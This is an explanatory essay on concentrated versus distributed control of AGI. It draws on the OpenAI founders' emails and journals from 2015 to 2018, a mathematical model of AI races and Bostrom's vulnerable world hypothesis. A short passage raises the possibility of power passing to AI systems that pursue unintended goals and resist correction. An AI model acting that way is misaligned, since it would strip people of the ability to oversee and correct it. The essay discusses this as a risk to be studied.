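# Who should control artificial general intelligence: concentrated and distributed control, and how the argument is used in disputes over AI institutions

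## What it means to control AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several large AI companies say they intend to build it, and people who expect them to succeed disagree about who should control it. Some favour concentrated control, in which one or a few actors decide how to build, use and restrict the strongest AI. Others favour distributed control, in which many independent actors make those decisions and can check one another. The disagreement split the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, within three years of its start in 2015, and by 2026 it involved the American courts and the Pentagon.

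### The basic terms

There is no agreed test for AGI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes it as AI with human-level abilities or better across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR also cites a 1997 definition from work on international security, which covers AI usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind proposed a scale of five levels in 2023. A system could meet one of these definitions but not another, which matters when a contract or law depends on whether AGI exists. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

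Developers train a model by having computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. The finished weights are computer files. Whoever has the files can copy the model, run it and train it further to change its behaviour, including to remove its safeguards. Everyone else can use the model only by sending requests to someone who has the files.

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. It comes from chips in buildings with a large electricity supply, and the company that trains a model need not own the chips or the buildings. OpenAI rents its compute, in 2026 mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI separately estimated that the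 five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's supply.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold already fits badly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, some of which advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that. The law still covers a company if even one of its models is above the threshold, but it doesn't require a transparency report for a model below it. In *backslashN's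 Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN sees a wider problem for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller ones might be enough. A reply under the post points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so the strongest models may still have needed more operations.

### Why control of AGI might confer unusual power

Power over people usually depends on other people's cooperation. A government needs soldiers and clerks, a company needs staff, and these people can refuse or leave. AGI in the 1997 sense could do their work, in as many copies as the available compute allows, so whoever directed the copies would not have to persuade people to do it.

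A lead in AI may also be self-reinforcing, because developers now use AI to do AI research. Anthropic makes this point about its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides outside evidence. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

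The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of it, because METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its team found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. The figure also measures one company's speed rather than its lead, and the companies' order would stay the same if rivals' models sped up their research just as much.

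However, in its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that freely downloadable models able to run on a personal computer trailed the frontier by less than a year, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if it stopped improving its models. How reassuring this is depends on how much can happen in a year. People who expect research to accelerate steeply think a six-month lead could be worth generations of weapons technology, enough for the leader to impose its will on everyone else. People who expect the economy to absorb AI slowly see the same lead as an ordinary commercial head start.

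### Five meanings of control

Power could end up with the AI systems themselves, if they pursue goals that nobody gave them and nobody can correct them. The forum post *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* classifies concentrations of power by whether AIs or people hold the power and whether anyone sought it. The argument over who should control AGI is mostly about people and their institutions, though the risk of losing control to the AI affects what each side recommends.

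Even when only people are considered, "control" can mean several things. In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested thinking about AI "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger, as a spectrum from one organisation in one country to many organisations in many countries. Matthew Barnett, in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (2024), agreed that this mattered but objected that "concentrated" has no clear meaning until the dimension is specified. He distinguished who develops the leading models, who provides AI services, and who directs what the AI does. Someone who calls AI concentrated because a few firms build it and someone who calls it decentralised because huge numbers of users steer it can therefore both be right. At the time, Barnett thought that development was becoming concentrated and service provision was consolidating, while control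 over what the systems did remained fairly diffuse.

That list leaves out money and political authority. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) covers both, and found AI companies using "democratisation" for four different aims: wider use, wider participation in development, a wider share of the profits, and a wider say in governance. Combining the two schemes, and treating possession of the weights separately, gives five questions.

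| Question | Nearest term in Barnett | Nearest term in Seger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the strongest models? | Development | Development |
| Who holds their weights? | Service provision, in part | Development, through model sharing |
| Who may use them? | Control over services | Use |
| Who receives the profits? | None | Profits |
| Who has authority to set rules or stop development? | None | Governance |

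The answers can conflict, because voters with a real say over AI might choose to restrict access to some of it, as they do with certain medicines. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance should take precedence over access, because access is only worth having if the people it affects want it. That seems right in principle, but it leaves open the hardest part, which is how to give people a real say. As they acknowledge, existing democratic institutions work only inside democratic countries, and public consultations tend to attract whoever volunteers. They put more hope in assemblies chosen by lot, which could in theory represent the whole world.

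A commenter under Barnett's post doubted that his dimensions were separate, arguing that whoever controls development or hosting can cut users off and would probably do so during a takeoff. Barnett replied by comparing the situation to Amazon's rented servers. Amazon has final control over the machines, but it depends on its customers' payments and could not use all that capacity itself, so in practice customers run what they like. Contracts and law could protect users further, as they protect a bank's depositors. He conceded that an observer might discover too late that control had been concentrated all along, for instance if a government nationalised the industry.

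The server comparison holds for most AI so far, but it weakens as the AI being rented out becomes more capable. A company with AGI could use copies of it to do research or compete with its customers, and at some point that might earn more than renting them out.

### One company that sells AGI to everyone

Suppose a single company trains AGI and sells access to everyone on Earth at a price anyone can afford. OpenAI's promise of a personal AGI for everyone is similar. A farmer and a finance minister could then consult the same model, and it is hard to imagine the use of AGI being more widely distributed.

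A company that sells access to its AGI still controls the training, so it alone decides what the next version will be good at and how it will behave. A customer could ask the AGI to help design a rival, if the terms of sale allow it, but would still have to find the compute to train one.

The weights also stay with the company. Customers send in requests and get answers back, so the company can alter the model for all of them overnight, and they have no copy of the old one. It can also keep a stronger version for itself. Theft of the weights would immediately change this. Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case, but Seger and colleagues note that within about a week the weights had leaked and were available for public download.

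Profits are harder to classify as concentrated or distributed. Buyers gain whatever the AGI is worth to them above its price, which could be a great deal if the price is low, but their payments go to one set of shareholders. A government could tax the profits, or the company could have signed a Windfall Clause. Under this proposal, which Seger and colleagues describe, a firm binds itself to give away a meaningful portion of its profits once they pass a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output.

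The company's board and executives have the authority to write the rules of use and to suspend a customer's account or a whole country's access. The state where the company is based can overrule them, and the owner of the data centres can do so more crudely by switching off the machines. Most of the eight billion customers have no vote in that state and no seat on the board. They can cancel, but this is hard for anyone whose livelihood has come to depend on the service, and one cancellation costs the company almost nothing.

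An AGI can be widely available even if one company controls its development. If the company published the weights, anyone with enough compute could run the AGI on their own terms, and the company could no longer stop a user who meant harm. It would still control training and could keep the next model to itself. Benefits can also be shared widely while use is restricted. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which a malicious user could use to find poisons. A few licensed researchers might operate it while everyone gets the medicines.

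### Legal forms and types of developer

Who holds authority inside an AI developer depends partly on its legal form. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus to insiders, and its directors must spend its money on the purpose in its founding documents. A gift to a nonprofit can also create a charitable trust, which requires the nonprofit to use the gift only for the charitable purpose for which it was given.

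Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the stock, or at least $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue to enforce this duty.

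Open weights are model weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download. Users can then run and modify the model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many developers instead offer limited access, such as paid use over the internet or downloads for approved researchers only.

A commercial developer answers mainly to investors and customers. A mission-driven developer says that a public purpose ranks above profit and builds this into its legal form. The difference matters when purpose and profit conflict, for example over a sale of the company. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider outsiders' interests only so far as this serves shareholders. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation, who must weigh more than money, do not have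 to pursue the best price when control of the company changes hands. They can put the mission first, though they may not choose to.

One organisation can be both kinds of developer, because training frontier models costs more than donors have been willing to give. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and, in the next sentence, that it expected to need substantial resources. A year later it created a company that could take investors' money. Brockman and Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, announced the company in *The OpenAI Mission* and presented it as a way to raise more capital for the mission. A critic can describe the same step as giving investors a claim on the mission, and the documents alone are not enough to decide which description is better.

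### Where the positions part

Supporters of concentrated control and supporters of distributed control often both fear that AGI will be controlled by the wrong people or by no one. They disagree on three questions of fact.

One question is whether having more AGI developers makes the world safer. Rivals can expose each other's failures and keep any one of them from dominating. But they also create race dynamics (pressure to cut safety work to finish first) and add to proliferation (the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors through release, copying or theft).

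Another question is whether wide use spreads power. The company in the example has given away much of its advantage if users can turn cheap AGI into independent wealth and influence, but very little if power depends on being able to withdraw the service or train its successor.

The last question is whether a stated mission binds a company once large sums are at stake. Much of the case for trusting a few careful developers assumes that they will stay careful. In its Charter, OpenAI pledged to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It also pledged to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The two pledges are compatible if the first concerns AGI's use and benefits and the second concerns its training. OpenAI itself judges when each pledge applies.

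## How OpenAI's founders argued over control, 2015 to 2018

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

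The exchange led to OpenAI and opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence. Most of the emails became public because Musk later sued OpenAI, in a case that went to trial in 2026. They show what people wrote at the time, but the two sides in the lawsuit selected many of them, and much of what the founders said in calls and meetings is missing.

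### Fear of Google and the choice of a nonprofit

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis would control AGI if DeepMind built it first. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk wanted to call the new lab "Freemind" to signal the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The founders' emails contain little evidence that Hassabis wanted such control. The Decoder (2024) reported that Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at the time, later dismissed most of the emails' claims about DeepMind as "absolute rubbish".

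In June 2015 Altman proposed his alternative, a lab that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". The lab's governance would be much less distributed, because whenever it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, the decision would fall to Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it. In October Altman added a safety board to the plan, starting with himself and Musk, which would have to consent, as a "second key", before the lab released anything dangerous.

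Musk was less settled on the legal form. In one November email he favoured an independent nonprofit, and in another he thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit on 11 December, saying that without a duty to produce financial returns it could concentrate on benefiting humanity (OpenAI, 2015). It hoped to become a leading institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

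OpenAI's announcement said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills. A copy posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) adds that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The version now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible", without "safely", so the original allowed for limits on distribution that the current text does not mention. OpenAI also said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world, but it did not promise to release everything it built.

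Within weeks, Hassabis challenged even this degree of openness. In an email to Musk on 2 January 2016, he warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and he linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the email with his name restored. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the essay's argument that if AI takeoff is very sudden and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

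Sutskever largely accepted this. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would make sense to "start being less open". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and said OpenAI did not have to share the science, though sharing helped with recruitment for now. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

The founders partly disclosed this view to *Wired* in March 2016. Brockman drafted answers for the magazine's fact-checker, and Musk approved them. Brockman wrote that OpenAI would give away all the benefits of its research but might hold back a dangerous technology. He also argued that many agents with about equal capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because if OpenAI withheld its most advanced work, other people might enjoy the benefits but would not have equal capabilities.

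### The need for more money

Brockman and Altman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so they wouldn't look hopeless beside Google, and offered to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI (2024), by then in litigation with Musk, said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why the lab needed much more computing power. Previously, a large cluster had let a lab run more experiments at once but could not make a single big experiment run faster, so university labs could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to spread one experiment across hundreds of chips, and the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete was now 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for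 hardware and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

Sutskever also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips designed by the startup Cerebras. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI was created. One of the lab's leaders was already arguing for concentrated control, although Altman had conceived OpenAI as the distributed alternative.

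Musk had doubted the nonprofit form since at least December 2016, when he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that it might have been a mistake because it lacked urgency. According to Brockman's notes of a conversation on 13 July 2017, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk sent them an article about China's AI ambitions and suggested that the risk of China taking their work was another reason to change course. Brockman replied by proposing that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit building AI and hardware from 2018, and eventually become a government project, for which he wrote two question marks in place of a date.

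On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step. Call notes from September, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), show that Musk and Sutskever broadly agreed on what that step should be. Musk wanted something "essentially philanthropic", structured as a public benefit corporation or an ordinary company, with the nonprofit surviving in some form. Sutskever preferred a new entity bound to the mission. They still had to settle who would control it.

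### Musk's terms

Brockman and Sutskever had explained their position to Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. According to her notes of 28 August, they could accept near-full control by Musk at first if he gave the company enough of his time. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Power over the company would have to be distributed after two or three years, whatever happened to the other founders. Musk replied to Zilis that this was "very annoying" and that Brockman and Sutskever should go and start a company. That month he also withheld his usual quarterly donation of $5 million.

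The talks continued anyway. Messages between Brockman and Zilis on 4 September describe Musk as fairly fixed on owning 50% to 60% of the equity. In one division of shares among The Verge's exhibits, Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a majority, 51.20%, and the other three founders 11.01% each.

On 13 September, Musk proposed a board on which he and the other lead investors would appoint four directors and the other founders would appoint three. He would hold a supermajority among the lead investors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 members, and probably to 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. Four of 16 seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that the founders should probably lose if everyone else they had invited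 onto the board opposed them.

Musk was demanding less than permanent personal rule, but the plan did not guarantee that his control would end. Adding a director would require the consent of all but one of the directors, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept their four-to-three majority. He thought such fights were unlikely because, in his experience, decisions by boards of sensible people almost never came down to a single vote.

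Musk also wanted to be chief executive. According to OpenAI, he said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it before, and needed the equity to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI published this account while he was suing it, and his surviving emails from the talks do not give those reasons. On 15 September, his wealth manager set up a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., as shown by the registration papers in OpenAI (2024).

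### The warning of an "AGI dictatorship"

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, and on 19 September they were considering a final commitment. The next day, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. They wrote that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world because thinking seriously about success had seemed hubristic.

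The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want this, but they thought his behaviour in the negotiation suggested that he did. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying he hated being chief executive. They worried that as AGI approached, he might decide to keep his control even if he did not currently intend to.

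Musk had argued that the others' greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that this power would shrink, because once the company was on track to AGI it would matter far more than any individual. They also said that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk himself feared Hassabis could create. They concluded that it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, especially when they could create another that prevented this.

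The argument would apply to anyone in Musk's position, whether or not he was trustworthy. It is strongest on resignation, since most protections inside a company depend on talented people being hard to replace. It is weaker on the alternative structure, which the email did not describe. Brockman and Sutskever were also still offering to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable" if Musk would stay.

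They also had doubts about Altman. They didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, noted that his reasons had changed, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals. But they credited him with holding firm on long-term control when they were ready to ignore it, and they thought the nonprofit had worked because he and Musk balanced each other. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the issue of control.

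Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over. He said the others could leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund it unless they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". He did not answer the argument about control. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Zilis soon reported that Brockman and Sutskever were also willing to continue with it.

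### Brockman's journal

Brockman's private journal complicates the case he and Sutskever had made, because it shows that he objected to Musk's control partly for the sake of his own freedom and wealth. In September, according to Fortune (2026), he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, and thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In an excerpt published by Tom's Hardware, he also wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. In the email of 20 September, he and Sutskever had admitted to financial motives, but only as a reason for having been too accommodating.

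Brockman's most damaging entry dates from 6 November 2017. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff. They still preferred a for-profit. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", using the founders' term for a public benefit corporation. He added that "the true answer is that we want him out", and expected that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him. Later in the entry he wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" and convert it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt".

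OpenAI says that Brockman was deciding against making a deceptive promise, and that he and Sutskever never accepted Musk's conditions. The diary entry partly supports this. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* notes that Brockman wrote it before and after a meeting with Musk. The line about a lie appears next to a draft of what to say, before his notes of Musk's replies, and reads like a warning to himself. Fortune, however, places the line after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. If they gave that assurance, the line looks much worse. On either account, the prediction that Musk could "correctly" call them dishonest is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation, although OpenAI maintains that Musk and his staff knew of their preference.

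The founders also discussed removing Musk from the board. Lopatto (2026) quotes the line "We seem converged on the 'fire Elon' route" from the journal. But the November entry also records Sutskever's feeling that it would be morally wrong to push Musk out, and they did not do so. Brockman's list of options put a public benefit corporation with an "appropriate control structure" first, a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third. His concern about control could have been sincere even though he stood to gain from the structure he favoured.

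### The Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

After the for-profit talks failed, Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI says this would have given it a budget of $1 billion immediately and more later. Brockman wrote in his November notes that he and Sutskever preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. In September, during discussions about whether Tesla should buy Cerebras, they had already objected that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholders' returns conflicted with OpenAI's mission.

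In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Members of OpenAI's safety team worried about its effects, and Musk rejected it as a threat to everyone's credibility. On 31 January he told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The only remedies he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI through donations, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both.

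Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, made the economic argument that night. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, which Google's parent company could easily afford out of roughly $20 billion in profit. OpenAI could not match that, and by publishing its research it might be helping Google for free. A for-profit version of OpenAI would have to build a product from scratch, which would distract it from research and expose it to pressure from investors. Tesla already had cars, computers and a supply chain. If OpenAI helped Tesla achieve full self-driving in two or three years, Karpathy thought, car and truck sales could pay for AI research at Google's scale. Musk forwarded the email, commenting that Tesla was the only path that "could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small.

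Brockman had argued the same evening for expanding OpenAI. He wanted to try to keep it a nonprofit and to spend more effort on safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Staying a nonprofit would be difficult, though, because he reported finding some interest in donating but a great deal of interest in investing.

Both sides reasoned from OpenAI's founding premise, which Musk had described in April 2016 when he wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". The others wanted OpenAI to stay independent, but Musk argued that a small OpenAI would leave AGI to Google, so it needed a backer of comparable size. Brockman and Sutskever objected to Musk's terms because they thought such a backer could become the dictator they had set out to prevent. Musk worried mainly about the balance of power between developers, while they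 worried about the balance within a single developer. Musk's plan might have produced a second strong developer with him in charge, whereas Brockman and Sutskever's might have kept any one person from taking charge, but they had not yet found the money to compete.

Musk said goodbye to the staff at a meeting on 20 February 2018. According to OpenAI, he told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, which he believed was the only organization that could obtain that much money. In late March Zilis reminded him that he was still technically a director, and suggested he send Altman a one-line resignation, effective from the day he had left.

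## The case for a small number of developers

People who want few AGI developers, or just one, argue that extra developers add more danger than they remove. They think competition is itself dangerous when developers are close to AGI. In 2018, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, which makes sense only if they are right about this. Many supporters of this view also expect AGI to put weapons within reach of people who would use them, so that every additional holder of the strongest models adds risk. They can hold this view without admiring the companies or governments that would end up in charge.

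### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of rivals' temptation to cut corners. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Each team's value falls at random between 0 and µ.
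- *µ* is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of precaution, s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0. A team that goes from full precautions to none gains one point. If the maximum capability, µ, is 0.5, that point is enough for the weakest team to beat a strong team that takes every precaution, but if µ is 10, it will seldom change the result.

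Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it expects to gain εse/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in races it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

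s = µ / (en)

unless this comes to more than 1, in which case every team takes full precautions. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero.

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, because at that level the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. When µ is 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

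| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The inputs are invented, so the percentages aren't forecasts, but the direction of each effect is informative. Adding teams raises the risk in every row, and lowering enmity reduces it. Knowledge of the teams' positions also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. A team without that knowledge has to choose a safety level suited to an average race.

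Extra teams reduce the risk only when µ is high and each team knows just its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. This does little to support having many developers, because at an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two only once µ passes about 3.8, and by then the risk is down to about 5% with either number of teams.

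Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, and building trust or sharing discoveries so that losing matters less. Taken to its limit, their reasoning favours a single project, because a team without competitors would choose complete safety. But this assumes that any team can achieve complete safety if it wants to. A real monopolist could misjudge its own precautions and have no competitor to point out the mistake. The model also counts only disasters as failures, so it would class a race as a success even if the winner used a perfectly working AI to rule everyone else.

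### Whether the winner takes all

The model also treats AI as a prize for whoever finishes first. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a forum post, disputes this. If AGI is a single "powerful oracle and army" that completes any task on command, governments will fight to keep it from everyone else. If it is closer to "intelligence on tap", thousands of industries will combine it with their own tools and infrastructure, and a government can protect its military secrets without controlling all those industries. Coming second would then be disappointing but survivable. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter as well.

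In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre, including 10 million working on military strategy and 10 million on drone manufacture. He writes that a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Current leads are much shorter than three years, so the comparison depends on AI greatly speeding up research.

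The race model's result holds up fairly well when the winner has less to gain over the losers. A loser's payoff is 1 − e, so if losers keep half the value of a success, enmity (e) is 0.5, and five teams still run at least a 60% risk of catastrophe when µ is 1. The model depends more heavily on the assumption that a single success ends the race. If AI instead improves over many years and many products, a developer that cuts corners may lose customers or face lawsuits long before its AI can cause a catastrophe, so caution could be profitable.

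Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic wanted to create a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety. By September 2026 he had concluded that developers in democracies should also agree on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Although his company is built around competition on safety, he evidently does not think that competition has been enough.

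### Access to destructive technology

A developer could be the first to build AGI, do so safely, and still cause great harm by publishing it. *Should AI Be Open* argues that publishing it would let "the most careless person in the world" set the pace of AI research. Hassabis sent the essay to Musk in 2016, and the Future of Life Institute reposted it.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extended the argument to all technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium,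 which are very hard to produce, and Bostrom regards this as luck.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

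If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the group has 8,000 members in a world of eight billion. Few of them can destroy a city now, but a weapon that was easy enough to make would let them do so, and the threat of punishment would not deter them. Bostrom estimates that even halving their number might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take thousands of such people or just one.

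AGI could be dangerous in this way if it helped anyone who asked to design a pathogen. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers should sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that the public doesn't own the machines. A few AGI developers could similarly keep their weights private, monitor how customers use the models and refuse dangerous requests. Publishing the weights would end this supervision, so supporters of concentrated control worry about publication even when the developer means well.

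Restricting access mostly delays the danger. Other people rediscover dangerous ideas independently, and Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best. A general solution would need policing good enough to stop almost every attempt at misuse, and global governance strong enough to stop any state from opting out. His example of such policing is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and AI looks for suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1% of world output.

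Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might end political progress permanently. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is pushing the world towards "easy nukes" and stresses the dangers of relying too much on governance.

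Even if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, it is a stronger argument for restricting access than for giving any particular group the power to restrict it. Some of the dangers he describes also don't come from wide access. In what he calls a "safe first strike" situation, a state can destroy its rival's forces without suffering retaliation, so fear alone could start a war between two governments. Two governments with their own AGI projects might be in this position.

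### Openness and the value of a lead

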